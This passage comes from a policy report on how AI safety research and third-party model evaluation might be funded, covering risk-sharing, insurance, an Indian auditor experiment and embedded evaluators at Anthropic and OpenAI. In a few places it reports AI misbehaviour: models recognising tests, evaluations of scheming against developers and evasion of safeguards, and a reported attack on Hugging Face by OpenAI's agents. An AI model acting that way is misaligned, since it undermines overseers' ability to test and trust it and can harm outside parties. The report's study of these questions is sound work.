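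Hassabis also suggests that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. This is legally riskier than sharing the cost of tests, because an agreement between competitors to delay new products can restrict supply much as a cartel does. US courts have exempted some conduct by securities exchanges and their self-regulators from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. A standards body without government oversight would find it much harder to claim that exemption.

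### Contributors' influence over projects

Companies that pay into a pool may expect some control over how it spends the money. With quadratic funding, they choose the projects directly. The AI Safety Fund put an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, between the companies and the grantees, although company experts sat on the advisory committee. Since Meridian closed, the companies' own industry body has run the fund. The change resulted from the closure and is not evidence that the companies planned to take control, but it removed a safeguard that Koivula and Tlaie had cited as a precedent about a month after Meridian announced that it was closing.

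The grants do not suggest that the companies simply bought research for their own products. Two of the 11 projects in the second round concern systems of several interacting AI agents, a subject on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers in their count of company research up to July 2024. Apollo Research's monitors for scheming could also produce unwelcome findings about the contributors' models. But a list of winners cannot show which other proposals an independent panel would have preferred, or which researchers never applied because they expected the companies to dislike their work.

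Critics say FINRA is too lenient towards the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, FINRA labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has an interest in the matter, but its example is specific enough to take seriously. FINRA also has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, and the planned AI authority would have neither.

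Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, wants independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards, as well as a clear timetable for making the system compulsory. Independent board members would help too, but even a contributor without a vote has influence if it can threaten to stop paying. In a fund that receives $100 million a year from five equal members, one departure removes $20 million, enough to make a director hesitate to approve a hostile test. Members could weaken that threat by committing several years of contributions at once and giving up the right to choose which projects their share funds.

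## Who bears the loss if the research fails or a pledge is not paid?

Default risk is the chance that a funder that has promised several years of payments runs out of money or changes its mind before paying in full. Research risk is the chance that the work does not produce what the funder wanted, even if everyone pays. Who bears each risk depends on the funding arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who loses if the work fails | Who loses if the funder does not pay |
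|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The researchers, who miss later instalments |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | The supplier | The supplier, unless a trustee already holds the money |
| Volume guarantee | The supplier | The supplier, if sales are low and the guarantor defaults |
| Bond issued against pledges | The donors, who still owe their pledges | The bondholders, once the issuer's reserves run out |
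| Retroactive funding | The researchers or their investors | The researchers or their investors |

In the example of the biological-risk test suite, the supplier spent $6 million for a chance to earn $16.25 million after running costs, so it needed a 37 percent chance of passing to break even. Suppose the fund has a 15 percent chance of defaulting, in which case the supplier recovers half of what it is owed. The supplier's average income from passing falls by 7.5 percent to about $15 million, and its break-even chance of passing rises to 40 percent. For this supplier, research risk matters far more than default risk. A university group that has hired staff on five-year contracts is more exposed to default because it has no profit to absorb a missed payment.

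### Backstops and correlated defaults

A backstop moves default risk to a third party, the guarantor. Suppose a donor pledges $20 million and has a 15 percent chance of defaulting on all of it. If the donor defaults, the guarantor pays the researchers in full and then recovers half of the money from the donor. The guarantor's expected loss is 15 percent of $10 million, or $1.5 million, so it has to charge at least that much to break even.

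Ten such pledges have an expected loss of $15 million, whether the donors default independently or together. But the reserve the guarantor needs depends heavily on which is the case. If the donors default independently, there is a 99 percent chance that no more than four will, in which case $40 million covers the loss. If they all hold shares in the same few companies and would all default together, the guarantor has a 15 percent chance of losing $100 million at once.

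The larger reserve makes the backstop more expensive. If investors in the guarantor want 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk, their return over five years would be $16 million on a $40 million reserve and $40 million on a $100 million reserve. Including the expected loss, the guarantor would have to charge about $3.1 million per pledge if donors default independently and $5.5 million if they default together.

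Even $100 million is too little if the guarantor invests it in the same shares as the donors. If those shares fall by 80 percent, the reserve shrinks to $20 million just when the guarantor needs all of it. The donors' remaining assets will also have lost value, so the guarantor may recover much less than half. If it recovers 20 percent, it loses $160 million. The guarantor's capital therefore must not depend on the assets that back the pledges. If the donors' wealth is in AI companies, a government or a foundation with diversified investments is a more suitable guarantor.

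A donor can avoid the fee by handing the money to a trustee at the start, but then gives up the growth it expected from investing the money itself.

### The contraceptive-implant guarantees

A supplier can also lose money if its product works but too few people buy it. Under a volume guarantee, a funder promises to cover the shortfall if sales fall below an agreed number, and the supplier usually cuts its price in return.

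The best-documented case concerns contraceptive implants, small rods placed under the skin of the arm to prevent pregnancy for several years. In 2012, Bayer and Merck charged about $18 per implant. Aid agencies wanted more implants at a lower price, but their orders were too unpredictable for the companies to plan a large increase in production. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact* describes how the Gates Foundation and its partners offered to guarantee six years of sales. In January 2013, Bayer agreed to charge $8.50 in return for orders of at least 27 million implants. Merck soon accepted a similar deal, which Sida, Sweden's aid agency, says covered 13 million implants.

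Legally binding agreements worth $340 million backed the two deals, enough to buy 40 million implants at $8.50 each. The Gates Foundation provided $120 million, and the governments of Norway and Sweden and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity, provided the rest. On the Bayer deal, the British charity and Sweden's aid agency, Sida, guaranteed $25 million each, which reduced the Gates Foundation's exposure by 57 percent.

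Both guarantees depended on the same demand, so weak demand would have triggered them together. After the Merck deal, the foundation was guaranteeing almost three times as many implants as the world had been buying before the price cuts. It would have guaranteed far fewer if it had negotiated with both companies at once. Paying out on a single contract could have wiped out the reserves behind all of its loans, guarantees and other charitable investments.

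The Gates Foundation was nevertheless well placed to take the risk. It funded some of the agencies that bought and distributed implants, so it knew more about future orders than the manufacturers did and could help increase them.

Demand grew faster than forecast. *Scaling Up Access to Implants* (Braun and Grever, 2020) found that purchases for 69 of the world's poorest countries rose from 1.7 million in 2010 to 10.8 million in 2018. The lower prices saved buyers more than $500 million. In Global Health Progress' *IMPLANON Access Initiative*, Merck reports that its 2018 sales to these countries were more than four times the guaranteed level. The Gates Foundation's *Empowering women and strengthening families* reports more than 42 million implants in the first five years, above the total guaranteed for six. The guarantors therefore seem to have paid nothing.

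Some of that growth would have happened without the guarantees. Braun and Grever note that demand was already rising before 2012, and the people they interviewed found it hard to separate the effect of the guarantees from that of the many other family-planning efforts at the time. The lower price also shifted some costs to donors and governments, because manufacturers stopped paying for most of the training that health workers need to insert and remove implants. A representative of one manufacturer said thin profit margins made it hard to win the company's support for new factories. *What Have We Learned?*, a paper on a different contraceptive, adds that global sales targets had driven the volumes more than countries' own demand or the capacity of their health systems did.

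The Gates Foundation decided against another guarantee when implants looked likely to run short again. It feared companies would start asking for guarantees before making investments they would have made anyway. Instead, it helped a Chinese manufacturer improve a cheaper implant and meet international quality standards.

A volume guarantee could also help the supplier of the biological-risk suite. If the fund stopped at 25 evaluation runs, a guarantee of 40 would mean the supplier needed a 55 percent chance of passing instead of 69 percent. At $200,000 a run, the guarantor would pay $3 million for the 15 missing runs, or $2.25 million if it let the supplier skip them and deducted the $50,000 each would have cost to run. With a 30 percent chance that orders stop at 25 and a 70 percent chance that they reach 40, the guarantor would pay at most $900,000 on average.

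The implants were a mature product, similar to one in use for 30 years. A sales guarantee does not help a supplier whose test suite fails its acceptance test, so it is better suited to evaluation tools that already work than to research that may not succeed.

### Bonds against government pledges

Governments often promise aid in yearly instalments, but the people who need it would benefit from getting the money sooner. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity, raises money for Gavi by selling bonds to investors. It repays the investors as the governments' instalments arrive.

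The amount that can be borrowed against a pledge is calculated like a mortgage. If a government pledges $10 million a year for ten years, the $100 million total supports a loan of about $81 million today at 4 percent interest, or $67 million at 8 percent, which a less trusted borrower might have to pay. The issuer also has to keep some cash in case an instalment arrives late. If it borrows $81 million and holds back a year's repayments, it can spend about $71 million at once.

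By April 2026, 11 governments had made legally binding pledges worth about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037 (IFFIm, 2026). IFFIm's bonds had raised $11.3 billion since 2006, which is more than the pledges because IFFIm uses some of the money from new bonds to repay old ones. According to Baker's *IFFIm Chair report* (2026) to the Gavi board, Gavi had received $6.6 billion, about 17 percent of its overall funding.

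Borrowing through IFFIm has cost slightly more than direct borrowing by its donor governments. In IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* for 2025, the average cost of all its bonds is 0.36 percentage points above a standard American overnight interest rate. The donor governments paid 0.26 points above the same rate when they borrowed for themselves. The difference of 0.10 points comes to about $2.8 million a year on the $2.8 billion of bonds outstanding at the end of 2025. Interest on the bonds was $92 million that year, so most of the cost of using bonds would remain if the governments borrowed the money themselves.

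In April 2026, investors offered $3.8 billion for a $1 billion bond that IFFIm will repay in five years. IFFIm (2026) reported a yield of 4.068 percent, 0.158 percentage points more than the US government was paying. In an early comment, CGD attributed IFFIm's low costs to its heavy reliance on Japanese investors and questioned whether those costs could last. That worry now looks less serious, since buyers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa took 68 percent of the 2026 bond and Asian buyers took 14 percent.

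Investors accept such low interest because they bear almost no research risk. The governments still owe their instalments if a vaccine programme fails. IFFIm has provided $316 million for late-stage vaccine research through the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, and IFFIm's bondholders would be paid even if every candidate vaccine failed. They bear some default risk, which IFFIm reduces by holding enough cash to cover the next 12 months of repayments. At the end of 2025 it held $1.5 billion, above the required $1.1 billion.

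Binding pledges also protect Gavi from changes of government. The United States, which is not one of IFFIm's donors, withdrew its support from Gavi in June 2025 and contributed nothing that year. GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker* reports that Gavi struggled to raise money for its 2026–2030 budget. IFFIm's donors could not withdraw in the same way, and they paid IFFIm $516 million in 2025.

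Raising money early can also mean raising too much. IFFIm gave Gavi $975 million for COVAX, the international programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines. When COVAX closed, Gavi had $480 million left. The donors let Gavi use the money for other purposes, including vaccine manufacturing in Africa and a fund for responding to new outbreaks.

A bond for AI safety would need similar pledges from governments or other borrowers that investors trust. A company's announced safety budget would not be enough, because investors could not enforce it. The sums would also have to be much larger than they are now. IFFIm's two bond sales in 2025 raised $250 million and £300 million, while the UK's Alignment Project had £27 million in total. Smaller programmes could more easily ask their donors to pay sooner.

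### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

A retroactive funder pays for work after seeing how useful it was. The funder avoids most of the research risk, but somebody has to pay for the work in the meantime. With an impact certificate, investors finance a project in return for a share of any later payment, much as they might buy shares in a start-up.

Suppose a research tool costs $100,000 to build and has a 30 percent chance of earning a $500,000 payment after two years. The payment is worth $150,000 on average, so an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return would pay up to $124,000 for the right to it, which is enough to build the tool. If there is also a 15 percent chance that the funder closes or loses interest, the right is worth $105,000, which still just covers the cost. If the chance of non-payment is 30 percent, the right is worth $87,000, which is too little to fund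 the tool.

Non-payment is a serious concern because the work already exists when a retroactive funder is due to pay, and the funder can often use it for free. The funder pays to keep a promise or to encourage future projects. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, found that willing retroactive funders were the hardest participants to recruit, since most donors think about what their money will make possible next.

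Manifund tried impact certificates in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest. Entrants estimated the probability either that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities, would arrive by 2043, or that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. Open Philanthropy offered two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, and *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* confirms that six entries shared the full $225,000.

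Authors could sell part of their possible winnings before the results are known. In an example from Manifund, an author sells 20 percent of any winnings to an investor for $1,000 and then wins $25,000. The investor receives $5,000, and the author keeps $20,000 plus the $1,000 from the sale. An author who won nothing would still have the $1,000.

Manifund also offered $50 for 5 percent of any serious entry, which valued the whole entry at $1,000. Since the average prize was $37,500, the offer was good only for authors with less than about a 2.7 percent chance of winning. More confident authors had reason to refuse and could look for a better price from other investors.

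Most of the authors Manifund approached declined to take part. Only five essays had certificates, and none of the six winners was among them. Manifund rated the trial 2 out of 10. It had contacted Open Philanthropy too late to become an official partner. At first, only accredited investors, who must meet high thresholds of income or wealth, could buy certificates for their own profit. Most of the investment would have come after the authors had finished writing, so it could not have paid for research that would otherwise not have happened. The trial shows that a large prize and a well-known funder are not enough to attract participants, but it leaves open whether investors can pick good research.

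The contest's history illustrates default risk. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, announced the original version in September 2022 with prizes of up to $1.5 million. The fund shut down that autumn when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy then ran a similar contest and accepted essays published since the original announcement. It acted much like a backstop, but it had no obligation to step in, and its prizes were far smaller.

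A separate Manifund trial worked better. Investors backed small forecasting projects, and the blogger Scott Alexander later divided $30,000 among 20 of them based on how well they had done. Manifund rated this trial 7 out of 10, though it thought the projects were not quite as good as those in Alexander's earlier grant programme. In 2023, Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects, of which $45,000 was through certificates and the rest through grants. For a later round, Manifund recruited five retroactive funders to award prizes in 2025.

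Manifund has since become less confident about small trials. In *What happened to impact markets*, it concludes that impact markets are not worth the complication at small scale, because good investors are scarce and coordination takes a lot of effort. It suggests that founders could instead set up ordinary companies and sell shares to small funders. A large funder could later pay the company a prize or buy its product. Manifund still thinks that impact markets are the best known way to coordinate large amounts of charitable money. But nobody signed up when it proposed a session on them at a conference that several of the idea's early supporters attended.

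### Why insurers pay for safety research

Insurance does not cover the loss if the research fails or a pledge is not paid. An insurer assesses a company's activities, charges a premium and pays if those activities cause harm. It has a reason to fund safety research, because less harm means fewer claims.

In the 1890s, when electric wiring was new and often dangerous, American fire insurers backed William Merrill, an electrical engineer who tested equipment for fire risk in Chicago from 1894. His laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, which went on to write safety standards and now earns most of its income from fees that manufacturers pay for testing and certification. Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. The institute crashes new cars into barriers and publishes the ratings, so drivers and manufacturers can use the results whether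 or not they helped pay for them.

Insurers set up shared bodies partly because they face a free-rider problem of their own. Suppose a $30 million test suite would prevent $60 million of claims, spread evenly across five insurers. An insurer that paid for the suite alone would save $12 million in claims and lose $18 million overall. If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $6 million and come out $6 million ahead.

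Research also depends on knowing what causes losses. Car insurers can learn which designs injure people because they receive a steady flow of claims. AI insurers have had little time to collect such data, and hardly any of it concerns catastrophes.

### AI insurance in 2026

Many general insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude claims about generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. But Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer cover for losses from AI systems that make mistakes or perform badly.

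This cover is mainly useful to businesses that sell or use AI products. Catastrophe cover for the developers of the most advanced models is much harder to find. Press reports in late 2025 put OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was far lower. The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on advanced AI do not require developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers also do not appear to jointly fund a laboratory for advanced AI, the way car insurers fund the highway institute.

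### The case for compulsory catastrophe cover

In a December 2025 article, Trout argued that governments should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but it did not fund the article.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies take too little care over accidents that would bankrupt them, because they could not pay for all the damage. Trout once considered this the main problem in AI but now gives it less weight. The largest technology companies could pay for a $20 billion accident, although some start-ups probably could not. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for such an accident.

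Competition seems more important. Reducing everyday errors gives a developer a better product, but customers will notice little benefit from making a rare catastrophe less likely. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have higher priority. An insurer that covers several developers has no AI product to rush to market and would pay for a catastrophe at any of them, so it would have reason to fund research that all of them could use.

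Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can limit it by inspecting its customers, charging riskier ones more, leaving them to pay part of each loss and refusing those that do not meet its standards. Sceptics point out that some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged companies to comply only on paper or hide information. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer reduces risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

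Trout therefore attaches conditions to the insurance requirement. It should cover a few major developers and the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It should also encourage the developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer cannot lose business to a more lenient rival, and the benefits of its research stay among its members. The rules should forbid pure captives, which belong to one company and insure only that company's risks, because a developer could use one to approve its own behaviour. Trout also thinks the scheme would work best if developers were legally liable regardless of fault, or were the only parties victims could sue.

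Insurers can also avoid competing with each other by forming a joint underwriting association, whose members share the premiums and claims from one set of policies. American Nuclear Insurers covers nuclear power plants' liability in this way, which lets many companies each take a small part of a risk that none would accept alone. Its members are insurers, so their finances depend much less on the nuclear industry than those of a mutual owned by nuclear companies would.

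### Catastrophic, correlated and poorly measured losses

A new mutual might have to pay a huge claim before it has collected enough premiums. Suppose it covers five developers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, or $200 million per developer. If the mutual charged that amount and spent 3 percent of it on research, it would have $30 million a year for research, enough to build the test suite from the earlier examples every year. But the chance of at least one accident in the first ten years is 40 percent, and the mutual would have collected at most $10 billion by then. It would need other insurers, the government or its own members to cover the rest.

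American nuclear operators deal with this partly by paying after an accident. If the costs exceed the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other plants have to contribute, which also gives each operator an interest in how safely the others run their plants. Like the ten donors with the same shares, AI developers might be unable to pay when the mutual needed the money, because a disaster at one company would probably reduce the value of the others. A mutual that relied on its members' wealth would need outside capital or a government guarantee for the worst cases.

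The premium would also be very uncertain. If each developer's true chance of an accident were 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. If it were 10 percent, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A decade without an accident would be weak evidence about which premium was right, because the industry has a 60 percent chance of that outcome if the annual risk is 1 percent per developer and a 95 percent chance if it is 0.1 percent.

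Trout's 2024 scheme for government insurance relies on a survey of experts instead of waiting for accidents. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will answer. It gives the highest scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy for a respondent who expects most others to be honest. Developers would take part because they know their own systems well, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Honest answers would still be of little help if all the experts shared the same mistaken belief.

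Even at a better price, insurers would still not want to fund some of the research. If a policy pays at most $20 billion, the insurer saves nothing from research that cuts the damage of a possible catastrophe from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The insurer has more reason to study accidents below that limit. If no insurer or government could survive the catastrophe, nobody would be left to pay. Trout's 2024 scheme avoids this problem because developers pay for the research in advance through their fees, which makes the fees closer to a tax than to insurance.

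## Where do the interests of donors, developers and governments diverge?

A donor, a group of developers or a government could pay for the $20 million biological-risk test suite. The suite might contain the same questions whoever paid, but the three would disagree about when it should be ready, who may see the results and what should happen if the results are bad. A funder can also pressure the people who run the tests, an effect researchers measured in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. The issue became urgent in AI in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

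### One test suite, three funders

Going by their incentives, the three funders would want roughly the following from the suite.

| | Donor | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, if nobody else is about to pay | Quick tests that don't delay a launch | Results within a budget cycle or before an election |
| Secrecy | Private questions, open methods | No leaks about its models or plans | Classified tasks where they resemble real weapons work |
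| Publication | Results for every model | Bad results only after it has fixed the problem | Enough to reassure voters, with details kept for officials |
| Choice of risks | Catastrophes that companies neglect | Harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers | Threats to its own country |
| Control | An independent board | A say over tests of its own models | Power to inspect and perhaps to block a release |
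| Exit | When someone else takes over the cost | When rivals stop paying | When the budget or the ruling party changes |

Donors want to pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the suite would cost $20 million and bring the public $60 million of benefit, but there is a 70 percent chance that a developer or government would soon build something equally good. The donation then adds an expected benefit of only $18 million (30 percent of $60 million), which is less than the suite costs. The donation is worth making only if that chance is below two in three. Donors therefore have reason to look for risks that companies underfund, but also to wait and see what others will pay for. That delay is a problem for a supplier that has to decide now whether to hire biologists.

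For a developer, delaying a launch can cost far more than the test itself. If launching a week earlier is worth $25 million, three extra weeks of testing cost $75 million, while one run of the biological-risk suite costs $200,000. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but received four and had to narrow its assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited time, information and access to models can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

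Developers also worry about leaks, and an outside evaluator may work with several rivals. METR, an evaluation group, sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation (METR, 2026), but such precautions cannot remove the risk. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

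Governments can justify spending on tests as national security, but security agencies may then want to classify the most realistic tasks. That would keep those tasks from foreign developers and most university researchers. But elected politicians need something to show voters, and a secret test that prevents a rare disaster gives them very little to show.

None of the three groups is united. Some donors care mainly about catastrophes, while others would rather fund tests of how chatbots affect mental health. A developer's safety researchers may welcome scrutiny that its lawyers and press officers resist. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, for example, warned in an open statement that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. In the United States, the White House chose a voluntary accord with AI companies, but California sued OpenAI over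 what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

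*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator, at 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen factories followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

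The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. A suspiciously large share of the auditors' readings, 73 percent, fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the repeat measurements. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

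The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat measurements.

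About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings under the old rules account for part of the difference. Limiting their influence shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine.

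Only the dirtiest factories responded, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close factories, or cut off their utilities, in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was only slightly too high. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 of benefits, but they stress that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

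### Which parts of the reform mattered

Every factory under the new rules received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements. Weaker evidence on paying auditors for accuracy comes from what happened when those payments began. Pollution readings under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old rules. But all the auditors in the new scheme became eligible for the payments at once, so another change at the same time might explain the rise.

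Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, and an example with AI evaluators shows why. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from each of two developers and then finds a serious problem at one of them. If developers choose their evaluators, an evaluator that reports the problem honestly loses that client and is left with $1 million. An evaluator that writes a lenient report keeps both clients unless a repeat test exposes it, in which case it loses both. With a 20 percent chance of a repeat test, the lenient evaluator makes $1.6 million on average. It would make more by reporting honestly only if the chance were above 50 percent.

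If an independent body assigns evaluators and pays them a fixed fee, an honest evaluator keeps both clients and earns $2 million. A 20 percent chance of a repeat test is then enough to make leniency unprofitable. But without repeat tests, the evaluator could collect the fee and do almost no work.

The experiment is good evidence that people who check companies are influenced by who hires and pays them. Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, although they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. The assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed for AI would copy the central pool, but it would also need some equivalent of the repeat measurements.

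Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for AI. A second evaluator can run the biological-risk suite on the same version of a model, which would expose invented scores, just as a second team can check whether a chimney reading was honest by measuring the same chimney. But if the suite measures danger poorly, both evaluators will get the same misleading result. Assessing a developer's safety practices requires even more judgement, and two honest evaluators might disagree.

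Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. They specialise in different subjects, so sending a biology team to study deceptive behaviour would be pointless. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complex work of this kind, though this also gives evaluators more time to become friendly with the company.

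Honest audits reduced pollution in an experiment where the regulator could shut factories down. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool might produce franker reports, but a developer could still release its model after reading one. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors might eventually start colluding with the people who check their work.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

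In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. This was a considerable change from existing practice. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

Publication rights were the main dispute in the negotiations that followed. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open to the evaluators' demands, according to a person familiar with the talks cited by Reuters in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

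On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. The six employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may share architectural details after an internal review if there is a strong enough reason. The team is also isolated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

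Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. These are fairly strong publication rights, because readers will at least know when METR thinks Anthropic has hidden too much.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to similar removals. Only METR is known to have the top tier's employee-like access.

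### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

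OpenAI gives outside assessors narrower access than Anthropic does. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo Research may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than one METR had proposed in October.

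Restrictions on conversations could matter as much as restrictions on data. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. An evaluator who can speak only to approved staff is less likely to hear, for example, that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline.

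Even when an evaluator learns something from a developer's employees, publishing it is difficult. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

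OpenAI replies that there are no established standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still valuable, because OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. That seems fair. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI, whereas the three researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site. Those researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, and one of them later complained that the agents' work was often wrong or hard to understand.

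### Who pays the embedded evaluators

METR's donors pay for its staff's work at Anthropic and OpenAI, because METR does not accept funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers. But it accepts large amounts of free computing from developers, in the form of tokens for using their models. METR uses these tokens in its evaluations and in its general research and engineering, so losing them would leave its budget short. It has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

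Less is known about payment for the other evaluators. ITPro describes what each of OpenAI's four assessors will do but doesn't give their fees. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role close to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it is assessing has a conflict of interest, even if it has refused once.

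Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, raises a similar issue because another part of Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt its AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

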